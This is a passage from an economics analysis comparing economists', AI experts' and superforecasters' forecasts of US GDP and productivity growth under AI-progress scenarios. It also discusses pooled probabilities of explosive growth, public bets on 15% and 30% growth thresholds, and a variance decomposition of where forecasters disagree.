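For 2025–2029 the unconditional medians are nearly identical and barely exceed the recent average of 2.39% that the study uses. The economists expected growth of 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. Because the economy grew by 2.1% in 2025, growth would have to average about 2.6% over 2026–2029 to match their forecast for 2025–2029, and about 3.6% to match the rapid-scenario forecast of 3.3%.

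Annual growth of 3.3% or 3.5% would be fast for the United States, but it has grown that fast before. The economy grew by about 3.3% a year over 2021–2025, partly because of the rebound after the pandemic. Karger and colleagues point out that growth last averaged more than 3.5% a year over a decade in 1992–2001. So if AI surpassed people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist would expect growth in the late 2040s to be similar to growth in the 1990s.

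The AI experts expected faster growth than the economists in the rapid scenario. Their median forecast for 2045–2049 was 5.3%, well above the average for the post-war boom, but it comes from only 47 people who disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave a median of 10% or more, and another quarter gave 3.1% or less. The 95% confidence interval for the group's median runs from 3.5% to 7.0%, compared with 3.0% to 4.0% for the economists, so the survey doesn't establish how far apart the two groups are.

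In the rapid scenario, 23% of the economists, after weighting, forecast growth of at least 5% a year for 2025–2029, compared with 36% of the AI experts and 29% of the superforecasters. Weighting lowers the economists' median growth forecast for 2045–2049 in that scenario from 4.0% to 3.5%.

The economists' medians are consistent with the probabilities they gave. If one weights their forecasts for 2025–2029 by the average probability of each scenario, the result is

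$$0.386 \times 2.0 + 0.474 \times 2.6 + 0.140 \times 3.3 \approx 2.5$$

which matches their unconditional forecast. The same calculation shows how little they would have to revise that forecast if they became more confident about AI. Suppose they gave the rapid scenario a 50% chance and split the rest between the slow and moderate scenarios in the same proportions as before. The result would still be only 2.8%. Most of the distance between their forecast and explosive growth comes from the low growth rate that they expect in the rapid scenario itself.

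The LEAP results fit this calculation. LEAP's economists thought the rapid scenario more likely, but their median unconditional forecast for 2025–2029 was also 2.5%. For 2045–2049 they were somewhat more optimistic than the economists in the main study, with median forecasts of 3.0% unconditionally and 4.0% in the rapid scenario. LEAP's 51 computer scientists had a median forecast of 5.0% for the late 2020s in the rapid scenario.

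### The range around the medians

The economists were far from certain. Their unconditional forecast for annual growth in 2045–2049 has a 10th percentile of 0.4% and a 90th percentile of 5.0%. Over five years, the economy would expand by about 2% at the lower rate and 28% at the higher one.

In the rapid scenario, the 90th percentile rises from 5.0% to 7.0% and the 10th from 0.4% to 1.0%. The 7.0% figure is twice the median but less than a quarter of the rate that defines explosive growth. Even assuming that AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, the typical economist saw about a one-in-ten chance that growth would be below 1% in the late 2040s. Some respondents wrote that rapid progress might bring social unrest, war or a loss of control over AI, any of which could reduce output.

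### Productivity and the number of people at work

Faster technical progress should also raise growth in total factor productivity (TFP). The economists' median unconditional forecasts of TFP growth were 1.2% a year for 2025–2029 and 1.5% for 2045–2049. The AI experts' were 1.2% and 1.7%. The superforecasters' were 1.0% for both periods, close to the recent rate of 0.97%.

According to Karger and colleagues, the economists' forecasts imply that TFP growth will accelerate about half as much by 2030 as it did in the late-1990s information-technology boom, and about as much by 2050. Measured against the recent TFP growth rate of 0.97%, the acceleration is smaller, at about a third of the boom's 0.65 points by 2030 and four-fifths by 2050. AI's implied effect is larger if TFP growth would otherwise have slowed. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes economic projections for the US Congress,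 expects growth of only 0.82% a year for 2025–2029, which is 0.38 points below the economists' forecast of 1.2%.

In the rapid scenario, all groups expected total factor productivity (TFP) to grow about 2% a year in 2025–2029 and between 2.2% and 2.5% a year in 2045–2049. A rate of 2% would match US TFP growth in the decades after the Second World War. It is about double the recent rate, which is a larger change than the GDP forecasts suggest.

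GDP grows more slowly than productivity if people work less. In the rapid scenario, the economists' median forecasts for 2045–2049 are growth of 4.0% a year in labour productivity, or output per hour worked, and 3.5% a year in GDP. Total hours worked would therefore be falling by roughly 0.5% a year, though this is approximate because the productivity figure leaves out farms and government. The economists also expected the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from about 59% in 2030 to 55% in 2050. That decline alone would shrink the workforce by nearly 0.4% a year if the adult population stayed constant.

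The economists who forecast at least 5% growth for 2025–2029 in the rapid scenario had a median forecast of 46.6% for the labor force participation rate in 2050 under that scenario, compared with 58% among the other economists. The higher-growth group evidently expected AI to replace workers on a large scale, which is also the mechanism behind arguments for explosive growth.

In the rapid scenario, the AI experts' median TFP forecast for 2045–2049 was 2.5%, the same as the economists', although their GDP forecast was 5.3% compared with the economists' 3.5%. Capital could account for the difference. Rearranging the standard growth formula, with weights of 0.7 on labour and 0.3 on capital, gives

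$$g_K = \frac{g_Y - g_A - 0.7\,g_L}{0.3}$$

where the g terms are the growth rates of capital, output, TFP and labour. With hours falling by 0.5% a year, the economists' figures require capital to grow by about 4.5% a year. The AI experts' median for labour productivity growth was 5.0%, so hours would rise by about 0.3% a year and capital would have to grow by about 8.6%. The AI experts may have pictured an economy that builds data centres and robots much faster, with about the same rate of technical progress.

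This is only a rough calculation. A group's medians for different questions can come from different people, so they need not add up. The weight on labour could also be lower than 0.7, since the economists expected workers' share of output to fall to 45% by 2050 in the rapid scenario. A lower weight reduces both estimates of capital growth, but the AI experts' figure remains about twice the economists'.

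### Comparison with official and private projections

Karger and colleagues compare the economists' unconditional forecasts with nine other projections of American growth. Five come from US government bodies and international organisations: the Federal Reserve, the Congressional Budget Office, the White House's Office of Management and Budget, the International Monetary Fund and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. The other four are from Goldman Sachs, Deloitte, the Conference Board (a business research group) and the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

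Eight of the nine other projections of annual growth for 2025–2029 are between 1.9% and 2.1%, about half a percentage point below the economists' median of 2.5%. Only the Office of Management and Budget's is higher, at 2.8%. The economists' median for 2045–2049 is also 2.5%, about one point above the only two other projections for that period, 1.3% and 1.6%. The economists seem cautious compared with the AI industry, but they expect faster growth than most institutions whose projections governments and investors use.

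The economists' extra half point for 2025–2029 could come entirely from the chance that AI progress is faster than in the slow scenario. In that scenario they expected growth of 2.0%, which is in the middle of the eight lower projections. The half point is also about the size of the increase Blanchard had in mind when he agreed with the Clark Center's statement.

AI progress before 2030 can't explain the whole difference for 2045–2049, because the economists' slow-scenario forecast is still 2.0%, 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points above the two long-run projections. The economists may have expected AI to keep improving after a slow start, or worried less than the official forecasters about an ageing population. The survey also showed them past growth rates, which are higher than the long-run projections and may have influenced their answers.

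The comparison is approximate for other reasons too. Some of the nine projections are for potential GDP, the amount an economy can produce without overheating, which can differ from actual GDP for a few years. Some also do not cover every year of the period, so the researchers filled the gaps. They used the Federal Reserve's estimate of long-run growth as its figure for 2029.

Some near-term official projections have since moved closer to the economists' median. On September 16, 2026, the Federal Reserve published a median projection of 2.4% growth for 2027, according to The News International's *Elon Musk’s 2027 AI forecast* (2026). The article also reports that Musk thought AI could double growth to 4% that year. The economists' forecast could still be right if that happened, because growth of 2.1% in 2025, 4% in 2027 and an average of about 2.1% in the other three years would average 2.5%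 over 2025–2029.

### From growth rates to the size of the economy in 2050

To turn the forecasts into a path for GDP, Karger and colleagues assumed that growth moves in a straight line from its 2025–2029 rate to its 2045–2049 rate. The economists' unconditional median is the same in both periods, so output simply grows by 2.5% a year for 25 years. This gives a GDP of $43.7 trillion in 2050, adjusted for inflation. Working backwards, the starting figure must be about $23.57 trillion:

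$$23.57 \times 1.025^{25} \approx 43.7$$

In the rapid scenario, growth is 3.3% for the first five years and 3.5% for the last five. In the fifteen years between, it averages about 3.4%. The calculation is then

$$23.57 \times 1.033^{5} \times 1.034^{15} \times 1.035^{5} \approx 54.4$$

The published figure is $54.7 trillion, and the small difference is probably due to rounding. In the rapid scenario, the economy would be 25% larger in 2050 than in the unconditional forecast. American output grew by about that much between 2016 and 2026, so the median economist in effect expected the rapid scenario to put the economy roughly ten years ahead.

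The AI experts' medians imply a larger gain. By the same method, their rapid-scenario forecasts of 3.7% and 5.3% lead to a GDP of about $71 trillion in 2050, three times the starting figure. Explosive growth of 30% a year would multiply output by 3.7 in five years, more than the AI experts' forecasts imply over 25 years.

These paths depend on the assumption about 2030–2044, for which there are no forecasts. If AI caused a burst of growth in the 2030s that ended before 2045, GDP in 2050 could be far above $54.7 trillion even if every forecast for 2045–2049 were right.

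The economists also expected much of the extra output to go to people other than typical workers. In the rapid scenario, their median forecast for the income of the middle American household in 2050 is $100,000, compared with about $93,000 when no scenario is assumed. The household's income would be 7% higher in an economy 25% larger. They expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth in the rapid scenario, up from about 71% in 2023.

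### Why the rapid scenario doesn't produce faster growth

Some economic models produce much higher growth than economists expected in the rapid scenario. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the American economy from 2026 to 2030 for the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and growth reaches 15% a year.

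The rapid scenario describes AI that can do more than this, yet the economists' median growth forecast for 2025–2029 was 3.3%. Timing explains part of the difference. The 15% is the growth rate at the end of the model's path, while the 3.3% is an average over five years that began in 2025, before AI could have had much effect.

The rest has much to do with adoption. In their extreme case, Korinek and colleagues assume that AI does almost half of the cognitive work. The economists in the survey expected far less use of AI, even in the rapid scenario. Their median forecast was that generative AI would assist with 24% of American work hours at the start of 2030, up from about 3% in late 2024. Helping a person with an hour of work is also a much smaller change than AI doing that hour of work alone.

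Slow adoption is a weaker explanation for the growth forecasts for the late 2040s. The economists expected generative AI to assist with 62% of work hours by 2050 in the rapid scenario, but their median growth forecast for 2045–2049 was only 3.5%. They must have thought that other limits on growth would remain after AI had spread through most of the economy, or that the fastest growth would already be over.

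Some economists expect faster growth than the survey's medians, but not an explosion. Moll and Imas, who describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI, think that its capabilities are already improving explosively. Their baseline is 4–5% growth for the next 10–15 years, and they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in that time. This baseline is higher than the median economist's rapid-scenario forecast for either the late 2020s or the late 2040s. It mostly covers the 2030s, however, so both it and the survey's forecasts could be right.

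A later round of LEAP produced a similar figure for advanced economies in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that panellists expected rapid AI progress to double GDP growth in these countries. If growth started at about 2% a year, it would rise to about 4%.

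## The probability that growth passes a high threshold

Economists can agree on the most likely growth rate but disagree about the chance of a very high one. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s if AI advanced rapidly. One economist with that forecast might put the chance of growth above 10% at one in a thousand, and another at one in twelve. To measure this difference, researchers have to ask for the probability that growth passes a specific threshold, or collect enough percentiles to estimate it.

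### Ten invented forecasters

Suppose ten people forecast average growth over the same five years. Nine expect about 2.5% and are certain that growth will stay below 10%. The tenth sees a 50% chance that growth will exceed 10%, so this person's median forecast is 10%.

The group's median forecast is 2.5%, and it would still be 2.5% if the tenth person had said 3% or 50%. The median probability of growth above 10% wouldn't reflect the tenth person's view either. It would be zero, because the other nine people would all answer zero.

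A pooled distribution averages the forecasters' whole probability distributions, so it keeps the tenth person's view:

$$P(\text{growth} > 10\%) = \frac{9 \times 0 + 1 \times 0.5}{10} = 5\%$$

This is the probability of getting a growth rate above 10% by picking one forecaster at random and then drawing a growth rate from that person's distribution.

The pooled figure also has weaknesses. It would still be 5% if all ten people gave growth above 10% a 5% chance, although that would be a very different state of opinion. It is also sensitive to individual answers, and would fall to zero if the tenth person dropped out.

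Real surveys have the same problem, especially if they weight their respondents. In the study by Karger and colleagues, the most heavily weighted economist has about 6% of the total weight, roughly thirteen times as much as the least heavily weighted. If that economist went from ruling out growth above 10% to giving it a 50% chance, the economists' pooled probability would rise by three percentage points.

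Pooling also tends to exaggerate uncertainty. Karger and colleagues cite research showing that an average of well-calibrated forecasts is badly calibrated. (A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time.) Each forecaster lacks some of what the others know, so the average distribution is wider than their combined knowledge would justify. This is one reason the study's main results use medians. The pooled distributions are better evidence of the range of opinion than of the true odds.

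### What three percentiles imply about growth above 10%

For 2045–2049 in the rapid scenario, the economists' median forecasts for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of growth were 1.0%, 3.5% and 7.0%. These can be treated as the forecast of a typical economist, but estimating the probability of growth above 10% from them requires assuming a shape for the rest of the distribution.

The usual choice is a normal curve, the symmetrical bell shape. Its 10th and 90th percentiles lie 1.28 standard deviations below and above the middle, so the standard deviation is

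$$\sigma = \frac{7.0 - 1.0}{2 \times 1.28} \approx 2.34$$

If the curve is centred on 3.5%, growth of 10% is (10 − 3.5)/2.34, or 2.78, standard deviations above the centre. About 0.3% of the probability lies beyond that point. Growth of 30% is more than eleven standard deviations above the centre, which makes it practically impossible.

But the probability depends heavily on which curve is used. The economist's 90th percentile is further from the median than the 10th is, so a symmetrical curve doesn't fit well. One alternative is to set the curve's width using only the upper half of the forecast. Another is to use a lognormal curve, in which growth is as likely to be more than double the median as less than half of it.

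| Assumed shape | Chance of growth above 10% | Chance of growth above 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, width set by the 10th and 90th percentiles | 0.3% | practically 0 |
| Normal, width set by the 50th and 90th percentiles | 0.9% | practically 0 |
| Lognormal through the 50th and 90th percentiles | 2.6% | 0.004% |
| No assumed shape | anything from 0 to 10% | anything from 0 to 10% |

The three percentiles by themselves establish only the last row, because they don't show how far above 7% the top tenth of the distribution reaches. The other rows depend on which curve is fitted to the percentiles. A normal curve has very thin tails, so choosing one nearly rules out explosive growth before anyone looks at the answers.

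### The pooled distributions

Karger and colleagues fitted a normal curve to each respondent's growth forecasts and then averaged the curves. For the rapid scenario, they also weighted respondents by the probability they had given that scenario, so an economist who thought it 20% likely counts four times as much as a similar one who thought it 5% likely.

Pooling the economists' distributions gives a wider range of growth forecasts than taking the median of each percentile. In the rapid scenario, the pooled 90th percentile for 2025–2029 is 6.42%, while the median of the economists' individual 90th percentiles is 5.5%. For 2045–2049, the figures are 8.43% and 7.0%.

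The next table gives the share of each group's pooled distribution that lies above 10% growth.

| Group | Rapid scenario, 2025–2029 | Rapid scenario, 2045–2049 | Unconditional, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 1.5% | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| AI experts | unclear | 10.4% | 1.4% |
| Superforecasters | 3.4% | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| Public | 2.0% | 7.4% | 0.8% |

(The AI experts' figure for 2025–2029 is unclear because the text and the chart in the study disagree. According to the text, this group's pooled 90th percentile reached 10% in both periods, but only one share in the chart is as high as a tenth.)

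The economists' 5.0% for the late 2040s is more than fifteen times the 0.3% calculated for the typical economist from the normal curve. Most of the difference comes from a minority with much higher forecasts. About a quarter of the economists put their 90th percentile at 10% growth or more, so each of them saw at least a one-in-ten chance of growth that fast. Even if the rest put the chance at zero, the simple average across all the economists would be at least 2.5%.

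Giving extra weight to people who expect rapid progress probably raises the economists' figure too. Economists who gave the rapid scenario an above-median probability also forecast faster growth in that scenario, with a median of 4.0% for the late 2040s, compared with 3.3% for the rest.

Among AI experts the weighting probably works the other way, lowering the probability. A quarter of them had a median forecast of at least 10% growth for the late 2040s in the rapid scenario, so each gave growth that fast at least a 50% chance. A simple average over the whole group would then be at least 0.25 × 50%, or 12.5%, compared with 10.4% in the table. The AI experts who thought the scenario less likely made more of the very high forecasts, and their answers count for less in the pool.

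The February 2026 round of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel, allows a similar calculation for a larger group. Of its 126 AI experts, a quarter had a median growth forecast of at least 11.1% for the late 2040s in the rapid scenario, so each of them gave growth above 10% at least a 50% chance. Half had a 90th percentile of at least 10.1%, so another quarter gave it at least a 10% chance. These two groups add at least 12.5 and 2.5 percentage points to the average probability, which is therefore at least 15%. LEAP's economists were more cautious, and fewer than a quarter of them gave growth of 10% or more at least a one-in-ten chance.

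All of these figures assume rapid AI progress. The economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14%, so it contributes about 0.14 × 5.0%, or 0.7%, to their unconditional chance of growth above 10%. That is consistent with the 0.9% in the table and leaves about 0.2 percentage points for the other scenarios.

The superforecasters' figures fit together less well. They gave the rapid scenario a 12.6% chance, and their chance of growth passing the threshold in that scenario was 5.6%, so their unconditional figure should be at least 0.7%. It is only 0.4%, so the fitted curves must understate the chance of very high growth. Someone who expects ordinary growth but gives a small chance to a boom has a distribution with a long upper tail, which a single normal curve can't reproduce. The AI experts' unconditional figure is also too low. A quarter of them put their unconditional 90th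 percentile for the late 2040s at 10% growth or more, which means they gave growth that high at least a 10% chance. The average across all the experts must then be at least 2.5%, but the fitted curves give 1.4%. The unconditional column is therefore best read as a low estimate.

In the rapid scenario, the economists' pooled distribution for 2045–2049 implies a 4.4% chance that the American economy will shrink over those five years, nearly as high as the 5.0% chance that it will grow by more than 10% a year. Without any assumption about AI, the chance that it will shrink is 7.2%, eight times the chance of growth above 10%. These estimates assume a normal curve, which may put too much probability below zero and too little above 10%.

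### The 10% cap

Karger and colleagues capped the pooled distributions at 10% so that a few extreme forecasts would not dominate their measure of how widely opinions varied. They note that some experts forecast growth well above that.

That is a reasonable way to measure disagreement, but it removes the difference between fast and explosive growth. The 5.0% of the economists' distribution above the cap could consist almost entirely of forecasts of 11% or 12%, or it could include a substantial chance of 30% growth.

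The difference also matters to an investor or a finance ministry that cares about average outcomes. A 5% chance of 10% growth adds half a percentage point to the average forecast, while a 5% chance of 30% growth adds one and a half points.

The respondents' 90th percentiles give some information about growth above the cap. In the rapid scenario, a quarter of the AI experts gave at least a 10% chance to growth of 15.9% or more in 2045–2049, so the group's average probability of growth that fast was at least 2.5%. The corresponding growth rate for LEAP's AI experts was 16.9%. Even for the late 2020s, a quarter of LEAP's computer scientists gave at least a 10% chance to average growth of 13.5% or more if AI advanced rapidly. The economists' corresponding rate for the late 2040s was 10.0%, so their percentiles give no such minimum probability for growth above the cap.

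None of these results give a probability for growth of 30%. Karger and colleagues write that no group forecast anything like a tenfold increase in growth. That is true of the medians, but neither a median nor a distribution capped at 10% growth would reveal a 5% chance of such an increase.

The thresholds also apply to five-year averages, which can stay below 10% even if growth is far above that level by the end of the period. Questions about the fastest single year avoid this problem.

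### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute asked in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament whether the world's real GDP in any year up to 2100 would be more than 15% above its highest level in any earlier year. Over four months, the 169 participants (80 superforecasters and 89 experts) made forecasts about catastrophes and new technologies, read each other's arguments and revised their answers. Some participants answered the GDP question during the tournament, and more did so in a survey at the end.

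| Group | During the tournament | In the closing survey |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (34 people) | 3% (78 people) |
| All experts | 16.9% (10 people) | 10% (58 people) |
| AI specialists among them | 25% (5 people) | 5% (23 people) |

No group in the table was chosen for its training in economics. Most of the experts studied particular risks, so their answers are not evidence of what economists thought.

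The superforecasters' answers are consistent and come from a fair number of people, but the experts' answers are much less reliable. The AI specialists' 25% comes from five people, so if it is a median, it is a single person's answer. The figure was 5% among the 23 AI specialists who answered the closing survey, lower than for experts as a whole. The specialists who chose to answer a question about explosive growth during the tournament may have been those who took the idea most seriously.

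Even the superforecasters' figures are imprecise. In the closing survey they gave a 3.75% chance to "transformative AI" by 2070, which the Institute defined by the same 15% rise in world output. Yet they gave only a 3% chance to such a rise by 2100. An event can't be less likely to happen by 2100 than by 2070, so differences of a percentage point probably mean little. People find it hard to distinguish between small probabilities, and the label "transformative AI" may have brought a particular scenario to mind.

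The superforecasters also gave a 13% chance that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace all human labour or bring about a comparably profound transformation. If growth above 15% could come only from such AI, their answers imply that it would follow by 2070 in at most 3.75/13, or about 29%, of the cases where the AI arrived by then. This estimate is rough because it treats two group figures as one person's beliefs, but it suggests that the typical superforecaster doubted that growth would pass 15% soon after machines became able to do all human work.

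Participants stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The Institute's later review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, discusses another question that will help to show whether the participants were too cautious about AI, namely whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%. But this question is about the technology, and someone could be wrong about it and still be right about growth.

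Other direct estimates are far higher. According to Karger and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if someone develops AI that can broadly substitute for human labour. Their threshold is twice as high as the tournament's, but their estimate assumes the technology that the superforecasters thought unlikely to arrive by 2070. The forecasts therefore disagree less than the figures of 50% and 3% suggest, though the 29% calculated above still implies more scepticism about what such AI would do to growth.

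### A bet on 15% growth by 2033

In August 2026, several people bet money on a similar threshold for the United States. They bet on whether, by the end of 2033, real GDP per person will have risen by at least 15% within a year (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026).

The philosopher William MacAskill, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet that it will. MacAskill staked $10,000 against $40,000 from Benjamin Moll, the economist who with Imas called 4–5% growth a reasonable baseline. Albanie and Cohen staked $25,000 each against $200,000 from Andrew Ho. All amounts rise with consumer prices. If MacAskill wins, Moll will pay the money to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks.

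The test uses official quarterly figures. MacAskill's side wins if, in some quarter Q no later than the last one of 2033,

$$y_Q \geq 1.15 \times \max_{s \leq Q-4} y_s$$

where y is real GDP per person and s runs over every quarter up to a year before Q. As in Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth, the comparison with the previous peak excludes recoveries from a slump.

Under another clause, only human beings count as "persons", even if official statistics one day include AI systems in the population. If the first figures put the rise between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties will wait for the Bureau of Economic Analysis to publish its third estimate for that quarter. MacAskill's side can win as soon as a qualifying quarter appears, while Moll's side has to wait for the first figures for the end of 2033, which are due in early 2034.

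With population growth of 0.5%, total GDP would have to rise by about 15.6% in a year to pass the threshold. The record rise of 18.9% during the Second World War would have been enough, but no year since has come close.

Each dollar from MacAskill's side is matched by four from Moll's. If p is the probability of fast growth, a bettor on MacAskill's side gains on average when

$$4p > 1 - p, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 20\%$$

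The document calls 20% the implied probability, meaning the probability at which neither side expects to gain. MacAskill's side should think the chance is higher, and Moll's side should think it is lower. Moll's own estimate may be far below 20%, because he and Imas considered growth above 10% extremely unlikely over the next 10–15 years.

The 20% figure also depends on a dollar being worth the same to the bettors whether or not the boom happens. In a much richer world, an extra dollar would probably matter less to the winner. If it mattered half as much, the break-even probability would be 1/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or 33%. MacAskill's side would then need to be more confident of a boom to accept the bet, while Moll's side could accept with less confidence that growth will stay ordinary. The charitable payment complicates this, since money for AI safety might be especially valuable during a boom,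 or might come too late to be useful.

A later description of the bet differs from the signed terms. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) summarises an account from November by the economist Arnold Kling. In this version Moll would pay $80,000 if he lost and receive $20,000 if he won, so the odds are still four to one. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is on MacAskill's side, and the economist Robin Hanson is on Moll's. Neither appears in the August document, so they may have joined afterwards.

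The same article reports that Gad Levanon expects US growth to average 3–4% a year through 2031 if there is no recession. That is above the economists' unconditional median in the Karger study and would be a considerable acceleration. But it is a forecast of the likely rate, so we can't infer from it whether Levanon would take Moll's side of the bet at four to one.

The bet's 20% is far above the economists' pooled figure of 0.9% for growth over 10% in the late 2040s, and above the superforecasters' 3% for the rest of the century. Part of the difference is that a single exceptional year would win the bet, while the economists' figure is for growth averaging above 10% over five years. The bet also covers the early 2030s, for which Karger and colleagues collected no growth forecasts.

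The tournament question was about world growth. The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output at market exchange rates, so if every other country grew by 3%, American output would have to rise by about 51% in a year to lift world growth to 15%. The superforecasters also answered four years earlier, before much of the recent progress in AI. But their question covered a period more than ten times as long, which should have raised their probability considerably.

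Bryan Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes a wager with a still higher threshold. Matthew Barnett, who thinks there is a decent chance that AI will supercharge growth by 2043, bet against Ted Sanders, who sees very little chance. Barnett wins if, by January 1, 2043, world output in some year exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak, the level Erdil and Besiroglu use to define explosive growth. He also wins if the world's consumption of primary energy rises by a similar amount. The energy condition could capture a boom in computing and robotics that GDP statistics measured badly, but energy use could also surge without a matching rise in output.

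Caplan, an economist, offers to bet Barnett that explosive growth won't happen, though he says he really hopes to lose. Like Moll, who also bets against explosive growth, he still takes AI seriously, and he thinks Barnett will probably win their earlier bet about AI.

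## Do forecasters disagree about AI or about economics?

Economists' median forecasts are far below the growth rates that Amodei and others in the AI industry expect. They may expect AI to advance more slowly, or they may expect the same AI to add less to growth. A disagreement about AI should shrink as the technology develops, but a disagreement about economics could persist even after AI surpasses people at most tasks.

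The economist Tom Cunningham compares published forecasts and their assumptions in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025). Karger and colleagues quote his conclusion that "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, forecasters broadly agree on how quickly businesses adopt new technology and how easily AI can replace human work, but disagree about what AI will be able to do. Karger and colleagues conclude the opposite from their survey.

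### Fourteen forecasts and their assumptions

Cunningham's list contains fourteen forecasts published between March 2023 and September 2025. The lowest is Acemoglu's, and the highest comes from GATE, a model of the world economy by the research group Epoch AI. Others come from Goldman Sachs, from the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, and from Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, who modelled AI that can do all human work.

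| Forecast | Effect on growth | Assumption about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points a year | firms automate 4.6% of tasks within ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68–1.3 points a year | effects like those of electricity or computers, or a revised version of Acemoglu's estimate |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points a year | AI replaces up to a quarter of current work |
| Korinek and Suh | growth of about 18% a year | AI can do every task within 20 years |
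| Epoch AI | growth of 30% a year by 2035 | AI can do most tasks within 20 years |

The effects are not strictly comparable because Acemoglu's figure is for TFP, Goldman Sachs' is for output per worker, and the last two rows are for total growth.

The table seems at first to support Cunningham's view, because the forecasts rise with the share of work that AI takes over. Ege Erdil, lead author of the GATE model, does not personally expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years, partly because Erdil expects such growth to take longer to arrive.

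But some of the assumptions are as much about economics as about AI. Acemoglu starts from an estimate that AI could affect 20% of American tasks, and assumes that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years. Multiplying the two gives the 4.6% in the table. The 23% depends on what AI can do, what it costs and how quickly firms adopt it. Aghion and Bunel used the same formula with their own reading of the evidence and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times Acemoglu's result.

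Forecasts also differ when the share of automated work is similar. Acemoglu assumes that automating a task cuts its labour costs by 27%. Multiplying the three numbers gives

$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \approx 1.2\%$$

Labour makes up only a little over half of total costs, so automating 4.6% of tasks raises total factor productivity (TFP) by 0.71% over the decade. By the same formula, automating 30% of tasks would raise TFP by about 4.6% over the decade, or less than half a percentage point a year. In the GATE model, by contrast, growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks.

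Better AI would presumably cut labour costs in those tasks by more than 27%. But even if it eliminated those costs entirely, Acemoglu's formula, which is meant for small changes, would give a gain of only about 17% over ten years, or 1.6% a year. The rest of the difference comes from how the two models treat investment and technical progress, which is a disagreement about economics.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also attributes the divide largely to economics, because economists see bottlenecks in production as serious constraints on growth. Comparing published models can't show how common each kind of disagreement is, though, since each model combines one view of AI with one view of the economy. A better test is to ask many people to forecast growth under the same assumptions about AI.

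### How the survey separates the two kinds of disagreement

Karger and colleagues used a method called variance decomposition. Variance is a measure of how widely numbers are spread, calculated as the average squared distance from their mean.

Imagine drawing a growth rate at random from the economists' forecasts. A computer picks an AI scenario according to the probabilities that the economists gave, then picks an economist, and finally draws a growth rate from that economist's forecast for the scenario. If Y is the growth rate and S is the scenario, the variance of the result has two parts:

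$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = E[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid S)] + \operatorname{Var}(E[Y \mid S])$$

E stands for an average, and the vertical bar means "given". The within-scenario variance, on the left of the plus sign, is the spread that remains when the scenario is known. The between-scenario variance, on the right, comes from the difference in average growth between scenarios.

Each part can then be split using F, the forecaster. Within a scenario, the spread comes partly from each person's own uncertainty and partly from disagreement between people about average growth:

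$$E[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid S)] = E[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid S,F)] + E[\operatorname{Var}(E[Y \mid S,F] \mid S)]$$

The between-scenario variance also has a part for each person's own uncertainty, this time about which scenario will happen. The remainder comes from people giving the scenarios different probabilities:

$$\operatorname{Var}(E[Y \mid S]) = E[\operatorname{Var}(E[Y \mid S] \mid F)] + \operatorname{Var}(E[E[Y \mid S] \mid F])$$

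To keep the calculation manageable, Karger and colleagues combined the slow and moderate scenarios into one, so S is either "rapid" or "not rapid".

### An example with two forecasters

Karger and colleagues illustrate the method with two invented forecasters.

| | Chance of rapid scenario | Growth if rapid | Growth if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6.0% | 2.4% |

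Both have a standard deviation of 0.9 points in the rapid scenario and 0.6 points otherwise. The average chance of the rapid scenario is 25%. A thinks this scenario four times as likely as B does, so A's forecast gets four times the weight there, and average growth is 7.6%. Outside the rapid scenario it is 2.24%, which leaves a gap of 5.36 points. The between-scenario variance is

$$0.25 \times 0.75 \times 5.36^2 \approx 5.39$$

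The forecasters' own uncertainty within the scenarios adds 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6², or 0.47. Their disagreement about growth within each scenario adds 0.19, so the total variance is 6.05. The choice of scenario therefore accounts for 89% of it.

Most of that 89% is each forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen. A and B's disagreement over the scenario probabilities (40% versus 10%) accounts for 11% of the total, and their disagreement about growth within the scenarios accounts for only 3%. They disagree mainly about AI, as we would expect if Cunningham's explanation is right.

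### The economists' results

The economists' answers produced a very different pattern.

| Source of variance in GDP growth forecasts | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities | 0.3% | 0.3% |

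Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about the economic effects of AI. Most of the variance in the forecasts is uncertainty rather than disagreement. For 2025–2029, about 98% of the disagreement is over growth within a given scenario, and 2% is over the probability of rapid AI progress.

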